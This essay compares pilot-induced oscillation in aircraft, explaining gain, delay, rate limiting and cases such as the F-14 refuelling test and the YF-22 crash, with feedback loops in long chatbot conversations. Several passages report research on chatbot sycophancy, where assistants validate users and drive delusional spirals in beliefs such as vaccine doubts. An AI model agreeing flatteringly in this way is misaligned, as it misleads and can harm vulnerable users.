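# Could conversations between people and AI assistants become unstable the way pilots and aircraft oscillate together?

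## What is a pilot-induced oscillation, and what would its counterpart in a chat be?

A pilot-induced oscillation (PIO) is a repeated swing in an aircraft's motion that the pilot sustains by trying to correct it. For example, if the nose is a little too high, the pilot pushes the stick forward, sees little response, and pushes further. When the full push takes effect, the nose drops too low. The pilot then pulls back harder, because the error is now bigger, and the response is late again, so the nose rises higher than where it started. Each correction is in the right direction for what the pilot sees at that moment, but by the time it takes effect, the aircraft needs the opposite correction.

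Some long conversations between people and AI chatbots go wrong in a way that sounds related. A user tries out an odd idea, the chatbot agrees, the user comes back more certain, and after some weeks the user is confident of something outlandish. Here too, it is hard to say which side caused the problem. Aviation engineers have studied their version for decades and know a good deal about what causes it, how to test for it and how to stop it. It would be useful to know how much of that applies to chatbots.

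### The oscillation and its name

The US military's standard for flying qualities defines pilot-induced oscillation (PIO) as "sustained or uncontrollable oscillations" that result from the pilot's efforts to control the aircraft. Klyde (2022), in *Pilot-Induced Oscillations and Control Surface Rate Limiting*, points out that, taken literally, this covers almost any wobble a pilot causes. Student pilots routinely balloon up and down for a cycle or two while learning to land, which doesn't mean the aircraft needs to be redesigned. Klyde therefore requires an oscillation in which the pilot's input is about half a cycle out of step with some response of the aircraft, such as its pitch angle, and the swing is big enough for the pilot to notice and for the task to suffer.

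Klyde also has a less formal way to distinguish a real PIO from ordinary overcontrol. In overcontrol the pilot drives the oscillation, whereas a real PIO forces the pilot to drop the original task and work on stopping the swing. The two can look identical on a flight recording, and Klyde thinks only the pilot involved can properly tell them apart.

The best-known recording of a pilot-induced oscillation comes from an early T-38 jet trainer in January 1960. It began with a small, fast oscillation between the aircraft and its automatic stabilising system, while the pilot was applying no force to the stick. The pilot switched off the pitch stabiliser and took over. Within a cycle or so the aircraft was swinging through plus and minus 5 g at 1.2 cycles a second, which then grew to 8 g, close to the aircraft's design limits. The oscillation stopped when the pilot got out of the control loop.

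According to the University of Liverpool's *Aircraft Pilot Couplings*, engineers call the oscillation "induced" because it disappears when the pilot gives up control. But the word can mislead about fault, because the oscillation would also disappear without the lag in the aircraft's response.

The US National Research Council's *Aviation Safety and Pilot Control* (1997) prefers the term "aircraft-pilot coupling", partly because it does not presume the pilot was to blame. The report concludes that most severe events came from deficiencies in the aircraft's design, especially in the flight control system. Accident reports often list pilot error because these events happen only while the pilot is trying to control the aircraft, which would ordinarily stay stable if left alone. Analysts can often work out afterwards what the pilot could have done to avoid the event, but the 1997 report argues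 that a pilot typically cannot find and carry out those actions in real time.

The other reason was that a pilot and aircraft can also get into trouble together without oscillating. The committee's example was the second crash of the Swedish JAS 39 fighter. It therefore used "aircraft-pilot coupling" as the broad term and kept the initials PIO for the oscillating kind, reading them as "pilot-involved oscillation". The US Air Force's flight test center prefers "pilot-in-the-loop oscillation", Malmquist (2012) notes. "Pilot-induced oscillation" is still common in the engineering literature.

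### Two kinds of loop

In *Feedback Systems*, Åström and Murray (2006) use the word feedback for two or more systems that influence each other. Asking which system causes the other's behaviour is then circular, so they have to be analysed together. Åström and Murray also warn that badly applied feedback can produce oscillation or even runaway, which are different failures.

A shower can explain a pilot-induced oscillation. *Places to Intervene in a System*, a 1997 essay in Whole Earth by the systems analyst Donella Meadows, describes one in an old London hotel where the water took at least a minute to respond to the tap. The water went from hot to cold and back to hot. The feedback loop runs from the water to the bather's skin, then to the hand on the tap, and back to the water.

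*Gain* is how large a response is for a given input, here how far the bather turns the tap for each degree the water is too hot or too cold. *Delay* is the minute the water spends in the pipes. Trouble takes both high gain and a long delay. A patient bather who turns the tap slightly and waits will get a comfortable shower even in that hotel. An impatient one will alternately scald and freeze there, but will mostly get away with the same behaviour at home, where the water responds in two seconds. The same applies to pilots. Most flying consists of practised, separate stick movements, and pilots' gain goes up when a task demands continuous precision.

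The same delay is a larger share of a fast swing than of a slow one, so engineers often express it as *phase lag*, which is that share measured in degrees, with 360 to a full cycle. A delay of a fifth of a second is about 14 degrees of a five-second swing and 72 degrees of a one-second swing. Severe PIOs almost always run at between 0.2 and 3 cycles a second, according to the National Research Council, so a delay of a few tenths of a second in a flight control system can matter a lot. At 180 degrees of lag, the pull on the stick takes full effect when the nose is already high, and it adds to the error it was meant to remove. Whether the swing then grows depends on the *loop gain*, which is how much of a disturbance comes back after one trip round the whole loop. The swing grows if more comes back than went in, and dies away if less does.

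The shower and the pilot are both in a *correcting loop*, where each response opposes the last deviation. Engineers call this negative feedback, though the term implies no criticism. A thermostat works the same way. In a *reinforcing loop*, or positive feedback, each response adds to the last deviation. For example, people with flu infect other people, who infect more. Runaway means that the growth continues in one direction, without swinging back, until something stops it, as when the flu runs out of people to infect.

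A runaway needs no delay, so the two problems call for different fixes. Shortening the pipes would stop the hotel shower from oscillating, but shortening the delay in a reinforcing loop only makes it run away faster. Lowering the gain helps in both cases. For reinforcing loops, the Whole Earth essay says this is usually better than strengthening the correcting loops that hold the growth back.

Aviation researchers know far more about oscillating failures than about non-oscillating ones. The National Research Council could identify very few non-oscillating events, found them hard to generalise about, and spent most of its study on oscillation. There is therefore a large body of engineering to borrow from if chats oscillate, but much less if they run away.

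### The chat as a loop

Current chatbots run on large language models, which are programs that produce text by continuing the text they are given. For each reply, that text is the conversation so far, including the chatbot's own earlier replies. The user reads the reply, may think a little differently because of it, and writes another message, which becomes part of the text for the next reply.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a mathematical model with four steps per round. First, the user voices an opinion on a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. The more confident she is in an answer, the more likely she is to voice it. Second, the chatbot draws a few relevant facts that the user cannot see. Third, it reports one of them or invents one. Fourth, the user updates her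 belief by the rules of probability, and the next round starts from that updated belief.

Each party in this loop also has *self-influence*, meaning that its earlier messages affect its later ones. People tend to go on believing what they have already said, and a chatbot's next reply depends on its last one. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) estimate a positive influence along all four paths, two between the parties and one within each, using chat logs from nineteen people.

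Beliefs, moods and styles of reply could all travel round such a loop, though belief is the one that has drawn attention. On mood, *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that the emotional tone of a chatbot's replies affects how users say they feel. Style could oscillate if a user asks for shorter answers, gets ones that are too short, asks for more detail, and gets ones that are too long. This is the closest a chat comes to a pilot correcting the position of an aircraft's nose, because the user has a target in mind and can see when a reply misses it. With a belief, the user may see no miss, and agreement can feel like being on target.

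The chatbot's best-known contribution to the loop is *sycophancy*, a bias towards agreeing with users and validating what they say. It comes at least partly from training, because developers tune chatbots on human ratings of their replies, and people often give good ratings to replies that agree with them. Tappin's *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* discusses a study in *Science* which found that chatbots from around mid-2025 affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did on average.

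A *delusional spiral* is a long conversation in which a user's confidence in a false belief keeps growing. Chandra and colleagues describe Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who began using a chatbot for office work in early 2025 and within weeks believed he was trapped in a false universe. In their model, a spiral is a rise, over the rounds of conversation, in the probability that the user gives to the false answer. They call it catastrophic if that probability crosses a set threshold, 99% in their simulations, before the conversation ends. The threshold represents the point at which someone might act on the belief, for instance by cancelling a vaccination. It serves a similar purpose to Klyde's requirement that a PIO be large enough to affect the task.

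The chatbot in this model validates whatever the user said in that round, without trying to convince her of anything. If she ends up certain of something false, that certainty came from the interaction. The oscillation in PIO likewise comes from the interaction, since the pilot wants level flight and the aircraft would ordinarily be stable on its own.

The names again raise the question of blame. Newspapers write of "AI psychosis", which places the problem in the user. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, prefer "AI delusions" for the narrower reason that a delusion is a symptom and psychosis is a wider clinical condition. "Sycophancy" places the problem in the machine. Dohnány and colleagues argue that neither explanation is enough alone, because the interaction can create risks that the person and the chatbot would not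 create separately. The National Research Council took much the same view of pilots and aircraft.

### What would have to carry over

The comparison is useful only if it helps someone decide what to do. That depends on whether lag and high gain, the main causes of PIO, have measurable counterparts in a conversation, whether the tests that expose a PIO-prone aircraft would also expose a spiral-prone chatbot, and whether the remedies for PIO would work in conversations.

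An aircraft usually settles when the pilot lets go of the stick, because designers make it stable, but this cure might carry over to chat only in part. *When the Loop Closes* (2026) is a case report about one person who had built a personal assistant on a language model and fed it a large amount of private psychological material. It reports that recovery took a physical interruption of the interaction, followed by sleep. That sounds like the T-38, but it is a single case, and one of the two outside observers who corroborated it is also a co-author. More fundamentally, nothing guarantees that a belief will settle when the user closes the laptop.

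No published study appears to have applied the criteria for PIO to a chatbot, so any comparison has to combine two separate literatures. Some recent work comes close. *GenCtrl* (2026) treats dialogue as a control process in which the user's messages steer the model, roughly as a pilot steers an aircraft, but it tracks the model's output rather than what the user comes to believe. *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) describes people and AI systems as nested control loops and draws on automation research, including the finding that people lose track of a task when a machine does most of it.

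*Delayed Verification Destabilizes Multi-Agent LLM Belief* (2026) comes closest to the shower example. It studies groups of language models correcting one another's estimates, with no human user. In its idealised controller, an agent acting on current information can correct by up to twice the error and still settle. If the information is five rounds old, the limit falls to about 0.285 times the error. The experiments provide weaker support than the formula. Outside code computed the corrections and gave them to the models, and the experiments did not establish a lasting oscillation.

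Pilot-induced oscillations occur in loops where the pilot is trying to correct an error. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) models delusional spirals differently, treating the assistant's response as positive feedback on the user's belief. If this model is right, a delusional spiral is a runaway, whereas most of what aviation engineers know is about oscillation.

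## How do delay and strong corrections make an aircraft oscillate?

The simplest pilot-induced oscillations depend on two numbers, a gain and a delay. *Varieties of Aircraft-Pilot Coupling Experience*, a chapter of the National Research Council's 1997 report on aircraft-pilot coupling, calls these linear or Category I oscillations. The aircraft responds in proportion to the pilot's input, so doubling the stick input doubles the response, and neither the pilot nor the aircraft changes its behaviour during the oscillation. Category II adds rate limiting, where a control surface cannot move as fast as the pilot commands. Category III covers cases where the aircraft or the pilot starts to behave differently partway through.

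### One equation for pilot and aircraft

A pilot might seem too adaptable for an equation, because people fly a sluggish aircraft quite differently from a responsive one. But trained pilots adapt in a predictable direction. Klyde, McRuer and Myers (1995), in *Unified Pilot-Induced Oscillation Theory*, describe a task in which a person tries to match an aircraft's roll angle to a target that moves unpredictably. The aircraft takes a moment to build up its rate of roll. The person learns to anticipate by just enough to cancel that sluggishness, and only a short delay remains. In another aircraft the pilot would anticipate more or less than this, but pilot and aircraft together would behave in much the same way. Engineers call this combined behaviour the crossover model:

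K·e^(−τs)/s

τ (tau) is the total delay in seconds, which comes partly from the pilot's eyes, nerves and muscles and partly from the aircraft's control system. K is the pilot's gain multiplied by the aircraft's, and it rises when the pilot flies more aggressively. If K is 2, a nose that is one degree off target moves back at two degrees per second.

In engineers' notation, dividing by s means that the stick sets how fast the nose moves rather than where it points. The National Research Council's *Criteria for Assessing Aircraft-Pilot Coupling Potential* (1997) compares this to a car, where the steering wheel sets the rate of turn. The term e^(−τs) means that everything happens τ seconds late. So the nose always moves at a rate equal to K times the error τ seconds ago, in the direction that would have reduced that error.

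The model is named after the crossover frequency, at which a swing comes back round the loop the same size as it went in. Slower swings come back larger and faster ones smaller. The model is accurate only near this frequency, but what happens there determines whether a swing will grow.

### Where the limit lies

We can find the limit by following a steady swing once around the loop. Its frequency is ω (omega) radians per second, and one cycle is 2π radians.

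The 1/s part puts the nose a quarter of a cycle behind the stick, because the nose keeps moving until the stick is back at the centre. The delay adds another ω·τ radians. The correction reinforces the swing when the total lag is half a cycle, so the delay has to supply the other quarter:

ω·τ = π/2

A quarter of a cycle therefore lasts τ seconds, and the whole swing takes 4τ.

The loop gain at this frequency is K/ω, so the swing keeps the same size when K = ω. Putting K in place of ω gives the limit:

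K·τ = π/2, or about 1.57

The swing grows above this value and dies away below it. If K·τ is less than about 0.37, the nose returns to the target without overshooting.

At the limit, the nose is always responding to the error from a quarter of a cycle earlier. It passes through the target at full speed because it is still responding to the largest error of the swing. It stops only at the far side, when the pilot's response to having been on target takes effect.

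K·τ is the correction a pilot puts in during one delay, as a share of the error. At the limit, the pilot has put in about one and a half times the correction needed before seeing any of it take effect.

| Total delay τ | Largest stable K | Period of the swing at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 seconds | 5.2 radians per second | 1.2 seconds |
| 0.4 seconds | 3.9 radians per second | 1.6 seconds |
| 1.0 second | 1.6 radians per second | 4.0 seconds |

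A total delay of 0.3 seconds is realistic for an attentive pilot in an excellent aircraft. The National Research Council's *Details of Aircraft-Pilot Coupling Examples* (1997), an appendix of worked cases, derives a limit of about 5 radians per second from this figure. The chapter on criteria gives 5.25 for an idealised aircraft with no delay of its own, and treats that as about the most a person correcting errors can manage.

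The two differ slightly on where the 0.3 seconds comes from, since the appendix attributes about 0.1 seconds of it to the aircraft. The appendix also links an aircraft delay of about 0.19 seconds to a high susceptibility to PIO. An excellent aircraft can therefore become PIO-prone with less than a tenth of a second of extra delay, which is roughly the difference between the table's first two rows.

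Because K·τ has no units, the same limit applies to much slower loops. For the language models correcting one another's estimates on information five rounds old, the limit was a correction of 0.285 of the error per round. Multiplied by 5.5 rounds (the five-round delay plus half a round because the corrections come in steps), this is again 1.57. So a conversation with hours between messages could in principle oscillate too, if the people or programs in it corrected towards a target strongly enough.

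### How much room pilots leave

*Gain margin* is the factor by which gain can rise before the loop becomes unstable. According to the National Research Council, pilots typically leave a margin of only about 1.5 in demanding tracking tasks. With a total delay of 0.3 seconds, a pilot with that margin flies at a K of about 3.5, when the limit is 5.2. A 50 percent rise in gain, whether from the pilot or the aircraft, then brings the loop to the limit, where a swing neither grows nor dies away.

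Klyde and colleagues express the same margin as lag, and put it at 20 to 40 degrees for a pilot giving the task full attention. In the crossover model, a gain margin of 1.5 corresponds to 30 degrees, which is within that range.

Pilots keep such a small margin against oscillation because higher gain lets them fly more precisely. A pilot who halved K would be much safer from oscillation, but would take twice as long to remove each error and might miss the runway or the refuelling hose.

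The limit depends only on the product of K and τ, so a gain margin of 1.5 also allows the delay to rise from 0.3 to 0.45 seconds if the gain stays the same. Gain and delay share this margin, so if both rise by 25 percent, their product rises by a factor of about 1.56 and exceeds the limit.

Pilots cope better with a change in the aircraft's gain than with extra delay. In a more sensitive aircraft, they make smaller movements, which keeps K about the same. Klyde and colleagues report that a change of 50 percent either way from the best sensitivity worsens the aircraft's rating by no more than one point on the ten-point scale that pilots use to rate handling. Larger changes worsen it far more, and an oversensitive aircraft is more prone to PIO than a sluggish one. Bachelder and Aponso (2022), in *A Theoretical Basis for Adverse Aircraft-Pilot Coupling*, quote a flight-test comment about an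 abrupt aircraft with a poor rating of 7 that became "almost perfect" when only its control sensitivity was reduced.

The pilot can't compensate for delay in the same way. Lowering K keeps the system within the limit but makes control less precise.

### Flight tests of added lag

The best evidence that lag matters comes from a flight-test comparison in the National Research Council appendix. The two aircraft configurations were almost identical except for their lag in fast motions. The calculated limit was 6.17 radians per second for the configuration with less lag and 3.54 for the one with more. On the ten-point scale, where 1 is best, the configuration with less lag was rated 2, 2 and 3. The one with more lag was rated 8, 10 and 8, and several PIOs occurred with it.

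Those two limits assume a pilot with no delay, which is close to how pilots behave once an oscillation is well under way. Klyde and colleagues explain that a pilot at first treats the errors as unpredictable and reacts to each one. After a while the pilot recognises the rhythm and moves the stick in time with it, with almost no delay, at up to about three cycles a second.

A pilot who locks on to the rhythm no longer adds a delay, but the oscillation can continue at a higher frequency, where the aircraft's lag alone amounts to half a cycle. The T-38 oscillation is probably an example. At 1.2 cycles a second, it was too fast for a pilot reacting to errors, whose limit is 0.84 cycles a second (5.25 radians per second), but within the 0.6 to 1.5 cycles a second that the National Research Council lists for pilots who have locked on to the rhythm.

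In one helicopter test, the pilot had to hover in a fixed position relative to a board on a vehicle that drove 100 metres in 20 seconds. With the helicopter's ordinary delay of 90 milliseconds, the pilot's rating was 5 and there was no tendency to PIO. Engineers then added 100 milliseconds of delay. The aircraft's bandwidth, roughly the fastest motion a pilot can control well without much anticipation, fell from 2.6 to 2.2 radians per second. Its phase delay, a measure of how quickly lag builds up in faster motions, rose from 0.10 to 0.17 seconds. The rating worsened to 7, and the recording showed a very clear tendency to PIO.

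The National Research Council thinks the delay was only part of the reason. A moving helicopter also shakes the pilot's arm, which moves the stick. This second loop bypasses the pilot's judgement and may have contributed more than the delay did. The handling standard for military helicopters left out this loop, and the pilot found that the delayed version handled worse than the standard predicted. The comparison of the two aircraft configurations is therefore better evidence about lag than this demonstration.

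Knowing the limit is also not enough to predict an oscillation. Bachelder and Aponso describe Category I as excessive lag that leaves the pilot little room to raise gain. They say it usually causes overshoots and wobbles, and rarely growing oscillations. But they think there is no reliable quantitative method for predicting how likely trouble is with a person at the controls. One reason is that nobody knows in advance how hard a particular pilot will push or how much that pilot will anticipate. They propose a new measure, but it is based on 108 simulator runs by a single pilot.

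### What raises a pilot's gain

Some tasks demand high gain from any pilot. Klyde and colleagues list aerial refuelling, formation flying, precision tracking, carrier landings and low-level terrain following.

In *Neural mechanisms underlying catastrophic failure in human-machine interaction during aerial navigation* (2016), Saproo, Shih and colleagues tested the effect of tight tolerances in a simulator. Volunteers with an hour or two of practice flew a virtual aircraft through boxes, one about every two seconds, and the flight ended if they missed one. The aircraft responded to the controls 0.2 or 0.3 seconds late. The boxes shrank every 30 seconds, but the path through them stayed the same.

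As the boxes shrank, the nine people in the final analysis moved the joystick further and more often, and the aircraft's response fell out of step with their inputs more quickly. Their pupils also widened, a sign of mental load and arousal. Making larger movements to correct smaller errors is consistent with higher gain, though the study did not measure gain directly. The boxes always shrank in the same order, so time on the task could explain part of the change. Saproo and colleagues found that time explained little of the change in their brain recordings, but they do not report checking its effect on the joystick movements.

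Stress can also raise a pilot's gain, as when the threat of a collision brings a surge of adrenaline. Narrowed attention raises it too. A pilot normally divides attention between several things, which limits how hard they correct any one of them. When they focus on a single quantity, such as the angle of the nose, they correct it harder. The task often needs this concentration, but the National Research Council warns that too much of it, which it calls "tunneling", can briefly push the gain too high and upset the aircraft.

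These factors tend to occur together. A difficult landing has tight tolerances, is stressful and takes the pilot's whole attention, so gain is likely to be highest on the flights where an oscillation would do the most damage.

### What sets an oscillation off

Most severe oscillations begin with a trigger. The National Research Council's *Aircraft-Pilot Coupling Problems* (1997) describes its basic feature as a mismatch between how the pilot is flying and how the aircraft is responding.

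To start a sustained oscillation, a trigger usually has to raise the gain or the lag enough to use up the margin. A push alone is not enough in a linear loop below the limit, because a harder push produces a bigger swing but the swing still dies away.

The National Research Council sorts triggers by whether they come from the environment, the vehicle or the pilot. Environmental triggers can affect either the aircraft or the pilot. Severe icing changes how the aircraft responds to the controls, while an obstacle on the runway may make the pilot fly more aggressively. Turbulence at high altitude has contributed to several serious events in airliners.

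Vehicle triggers include hydraulic or sensor failures, and an autopilot that disconnects when the aircraft is out of trim, so the pilot suddenly has to take over and correct it. In one case, even a loose seat triggered an oscillation, because it changed the accelerations that the pilot felt.

A pilot can trigger an oscillation by overreacting, failing to react or reacting to the wrong thing. Novice helicopter pilots, for instance, often try to hover by correcting the helicopter's position directly, while experienced pilots control its position by correcting its tilt. A helicopter has to tilt before it picks up speed, and pick up speed before its position changes, so a novice who watches only the position sees the effect of each correction much later than an experienced pilot would in the same aircraft.

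These classes overlap because one trigger often leads to another. A near-collision is an environmental trigger, but the oscillation may come from the pilot's alarmed response to it. Klyde and colleagues accept that triggers are almost certainly too many and varied to eliminate them all, but they still think it worthwhile to remove the ones engineers can find.

### Letting go

Releasing the stick reduces the pilot's gain to zero and is the usual first remedy for mild oscillations in a stable aircraft. For pilots who are still getting used to an aircraft, the lasting remedy is practice.

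The Saab J-35 fighter shows how common the harmless, learning kind can be. Testing in 1960 produced 15 oscillation incidents, and in 7 of them the pilot was flying the J-35 for the first time. The National Research Council doesn't give the total number of flights, but a pilot has only one first flight in any type, so 7 out of 15 is probably far more than chance would produce. This happens because a pilot new to an aircraft hasn't yet learned how much to anticipate or how far to move the stick, and sometimes sets the gain too high. The other 8 incidents happened to pilots who had flown the type before, so first-flight inexperience can't explain all of them.

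Practice does not help if the aircraft has too much lag or leaves the pilot too little room to raise the gain. The National Research Council regards these as design flaws that engineers should remove for safety. Even the best-adapted pilot may fly such an aircraft for years without trouble, then end up in a severe oscillation when a task demands more gain than the loop can tolerate.

Letting go may then be impossible, because the pilot still has to keep the aircraft away from the ground or another aircraft. In April 1995 an Airbus A320 was approaching Washington National Airport in winds gusting to 25 knots. At 140 feet it began to roll from side to side, probably because a gust caught it as the captain was finishing the last turn. The captain made 12 large, rapid movements of the sidestick, most of them as far as it would go, and the rolls reached about 15 degrees. The aircraft was so low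 that the captain could hardly release the stick and wait for it to settle. The crew abandoned the approach about 12 seconds into the oscillation, when the aircraft was less than 50 feet up. The rolling lasted 30 seconds in all, and the aircraft later landed safely.

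## Why did the flight-test incidents start so suddenly?

In the loops described so far, the delay stays the same however far the pilot moves the stick. A pilot who gradually flies such an aircraft harder gets some warning, because each wobble takes longer to die away as the loop gets closer to instability. The worst flight-test incidents came without that warning. Test pilots call this a "cliff". The aircraft handles well until the pilot moves the stick slightly further than before, and within seconds it is swinging violently.

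The incidents usually start suddenly because of rate limiting. A control surface can move only so fast, and when its commands change faster than that, it falls behind and the delay grows. AGARD's *Flight Vehicle Integration Panel Workshop on Pilot Induced Oscillations* (1995), a report from NATO's aerospace research advisory group, notes that rate limiting was present in all the catastrophic oscillations on record.

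### How a control surface falls behind

A hydraulic actuator moves each control surface towards the position that the pilot and the flight computer command. In Klyde's simple model, the surface moves faster the further it is from that position, up to a maximum speed. In a worked example, the maximum is 40 degrees per second and the command swings smoothly back and forth at 5 radians per second, or about 0.8 cycles a second.

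When the command swings 5 degrees to either side, the surface follows it closely, about 0.05 seconds late. With a 9-degree swing, the surface reaches its top speed for part of each cycle, but its position still follows the command almost as well. With a 15-degree swing, it moves at its top speed of 40 degrees per second nearly all the time, going one way until it meets the command coming back, then reversing. A graph of its position now shows a triangular wave instead of a smooth one.

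The highest speed of a smooth swing is its amplitude multiplied by its frequency. In this example, rate limiting begins at an amplitude of 8 degrees, where the command reaches the limit of 40 degrees per second. According to the National Research Council, rate limiting is fully developed at 1.862 times that amplitude, which is about 15 degrees here.

Beyond that point, a larger command can't make the surface swing any wider. The surface has a quarter of a cycle, or 0.31 seconds, to get from the middle of its swing to the end, and at top speed it covers 12.6 degrees in that time. A larger command only makes it turn round later. For a surface with no other source of lag, the extra delay works out as follows:

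| Commanded swing to either side | Highest speed demanded | Extra delay |
|---|---|---|
| 5 degrees | 25 degrees per second | none |
| 9 degrees | 45 degrees per second | almost none |
| 15 degrees | 75 degrees per second | 0.12 seconds |
| 20 degrees | 100 degrees per second | 0.18 seconds |
| 30 degrees | 150 degrees per second | 0.23 seconds |

For very large commands, the extra delay approaches a quarter of a cycle, which in the crossover model is enough to make the pilot's corrections reinforce the oscillation.

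The National Research Council considers an aircraft with excellent handling whose pilot is already flying with a margin of only about 25 degrees of lag. It estimates that moving the stick 10 to 20 percent further can use up that margin. The aircraft then swings at about 3.5 radians per second, where the limit had been about 5. This is equivalent to the aircraft's own delay suddenly rising by 0.12 seconds, from about 0.1 to 0.22, and it makes an excellent aircraft PIO-prone without any fault or damage.

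The delay in the table rises steeply but smoothly, so it doesn't fully explain why the incidents started so suddenly. The rest of the explanation is the pilot's response to the delay. A reinforcing loop forms inside the correcting one, as extra delay makes the errors bigger, the pilot corrects them with larger movements, and those movements add more delay.

### Two stable outcomes

With rate limiting, a hard enough push can start a lasting oscillation, even in an aircraft that recovers normally from a gentle push. In a linear loop below its stability limit, any oscillation would die out, however hard the push.

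In *Effect of Actuator Saturation on Pilot-Induced Oscillation*, Nguyen, Lowenberg and Neild (2021) modelled the X-15 rocket plane, which oscillated while landing from its first flight in 1959. They represented the pilot by a single fixed gain, with a normal value of 1. With no limit on how fast the tail could move, the model stayed stable until the gain reached 7.1. When they limited the tail to 15 degrees per second, steady flight was still stable up to a gain of 7.1, but a sustained oscillation was also possible from 2.4 upwards.

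Between those two gains, the same aircraft with the same pilot can fly steadily or oscillate indefinitely, depending on what has just happened to it. In a simulation at a gain of 2.41, a small disturbance died away, but a larger one started a lasting oscillation. Once the model was oscillating, the gain had to fall below 2.4, not just below 7.1, for the oscillation to stop.

The only benefit of a faster actuator was that it took a bigger disturbance to start the oscillation. The oscillation was still possible from a gain of 2.4, and it was larger once it started.

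Nguyen and colleagues found a similar jump in a model of the Space Shuttle *Enterprise*, which had a PIO on its last landing test. They set the delay to 0.4 seconds, the worst case NASA had considered, and moved the model's stick steadily back and forth, 15 degrees each way, at 1.55 radians per second. The aircraft's response could lag the stick by either 22 or 177 degrees, and a single disturbance was enough to switch it from one to the other.

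The larger lag was much harder to remove than to trigger. The stick movement had to shrink from 15 degrees to 3.9 before the larger lag disappeared, and until then the aircraft's swing hardly changed. A pilot who halved the stick movements would therefore see almost no improvement, and might reasonably conclude that this was the wrong remedy. Nguyen and colleagues think the only way to recover would be to release the stick, which a pilot can hardly do just above a runway.

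These calculations show that the jump can happen, but not how often it does. Real pilots change what they do, whereas the X-15 calculation treated the pilot as a constant, and the *Enterprise* model moved the stick in a fixed rhythm, with no pilot responding to the aircraft.

Rate limiting that appears in an accident recording also may not have started the oscillation, because any large, fast swing will drive the control surfaces to their top speed. Klyde concludes that rate limiting can trigger a PIO, that a PIO can cause rate limiting, and that severe rate limiting can occur without a PIO. To separate these possibilities, we would want to compare the same aircraft doing the same task with faster and slower control surfaces. The F-14 tests described below come close to that comparison.

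### Why the pilot doesn't feel it

Pilots of some older aircraft could feel rate limiting through the stick. Rods and cables connected the stick to a hydraulic valve at the control surface. If the pilot moved the stick faster than the surface could follow, the valve hit its stops and the stick became stiff. According to the National Research Council, this typically kept the stick's command within about 2 degrees of the surface's actual position, so a long lag couldn't build up.

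Designers of later mechanical systems gave the valve more room to travel, which removed the stiffness that had warned pilots. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the stick only sends an electrical signal to a computer, so it moves freely even as the surface falls further behind. The pilot's only clue is that the aircraft isn't responding as it should.

Pilots often mistake a pilot-induced oscillation (PIO) for a breakdown. AGARD reports that they typically feel totally disconnected from the aircraft. The pilot of the YF-22, a prototype fighter that crashed in 1992, knew there was a control problem but not that it was a PIO. "I thought something had broken", the pilot said afterwards. The pilot saw no warning lights because every part was working as designed.

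A control failure and an oscillation between pilot and aircraft call for different responses. A pilot who mistakes the oscillation for a control failure has good reason to keep trying to regain control, but those attempts keep the oscillation going.

### The F-14 refuelling test

Around 1990, the US Navy tested whether an F-14 fighter could refuel in the air and land on a ship using its backup hydraulic system. The backup could move the tail surfaces at only 10 degrees per second, compared with 35 normally. The test team recognised that this might cause an oscillation, so they planned the refuelling test in small steps. The pilot would fly closer and closer behind the tanker, and finally push the fuel probe into the basket at the end of the tanker's hose.

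The aircraft handled very well at every step, down to about 5 feet from the basket, so the team went ahead. The oscillation began as soon as the probe made contact. The pilot immediately cut the power and extended the speedbrakes. Even so, the F-14 rose above the top of the tanker's tail fin and rolled to a 90-degree bank before the probe came free. A photo aircraft flying 500 feet to one side had to manoeuvre hard to avoid a collision.

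Recordings from a later flight, where much the same thing happened, showed why the cautious approach had been misleading. For most of the approach, the pilot had been flying in formation with the tanker. In the last 2 or 3 feet, the pilot began to aim at the basket, which required precision of inches rather than feet. The pilot's stick movements tripled in size in the seconds before contact.

The incidents started suddenly because the pilot had to work much harder at the very end, even though the team had reduced the distance gradually. Suppose the tail had been moving at just under 10 degrees per second during the formation flying. Stick movements three times as large, at the same rhythm, would then require almost 30 degrees per second. A normal F-14 tail could have moved that fast, but the backup system could not move it at that speed.

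Klyde later analysed recordings from the test programme, and one comparison is good evidence about the effect of the slow tail. At 200 knots, with its automatic stabilisation switched off, the F-14 completed a hook-up and the pilot rated it 5 on the ten-point scale. At the same speed and almost the same altitude, but on the backup system, two attempts ended in severe oscillations. The pilot had to abandon both and gave the worst possible rating, 10.

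Three runs is a small sample, and the stabilisation also mattered. In another run, at 307 knots with the stabilisation switched off, the pilot rated the aircraft 8 even though there was no significant rate limiting. But in the runs at 200 knots, the slow tail is the most obvious difference, and the triangular wave appears in the recordings.

In a longer run on the backup system, the pilot tracked the basket for about a minute without trying to connect. The aircraft oscillated from about 5 to 22 seconds into the run, flew calmly for about 20 seconds, and then began a second, smaller oscillation. Anyone who tested the aircraft only during the calm period would have thought it was fine.

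### The YF-22 crash

In the YF-22, the limit on how fast the tail could move combined with a sudden change in the aircraft's gain. On 25 April 1992, the aircraft made two low passes over the runway at Edwards Air Force Base for a photo session. After the first, the pilot raised the landing gear and climbed away without trouble. On the second, the pilot selected afterburner and raised the gear again, and the nose began to swing up and down at a height of about 40 feet. After four or five swings, the aircraft hit the runway. The pilot got out safely, but the aircraft was a write-off.

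Investigators found no malfunction. The aircraft's engine nozzles could tilt to help raise or lower the nose. Because this system was on, raising the gear had automatically made a given stick movement command a much faster rotation. The designers had chosen that setting for steep manoeuvres at high altitude and had never analysed it for slow flight near the ground. The test procedures required the crew to switch the nozzle system off at low altitude, but the team had not done so.

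The National Research Council reports that small stick movements just before the oscillation had already brought the tail close to its top speed of 60 degrees per second. The aircraft then oscillated at 0.67 cycles per second, or 4.2 radians per second. At that frequency, the tail would have to move faster than its top speed to swing smoothly more than about 14 degrees to either side. The recording shows it reaching about 20 degrees, which would have required 84 degrees per second in a smooth swing.

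The recorded figures are consistent with the tail and nozzles moving at their maximum speeds almost the whole time. If the tail had always moved at its limit of 60 degrees per second, it would have traced a triangular wave reaching about 22 degrees, slightly more than it did. The nozzles, at their limit of 40 degrees per second, would have reached about 15 degrees, and they reached about 14.

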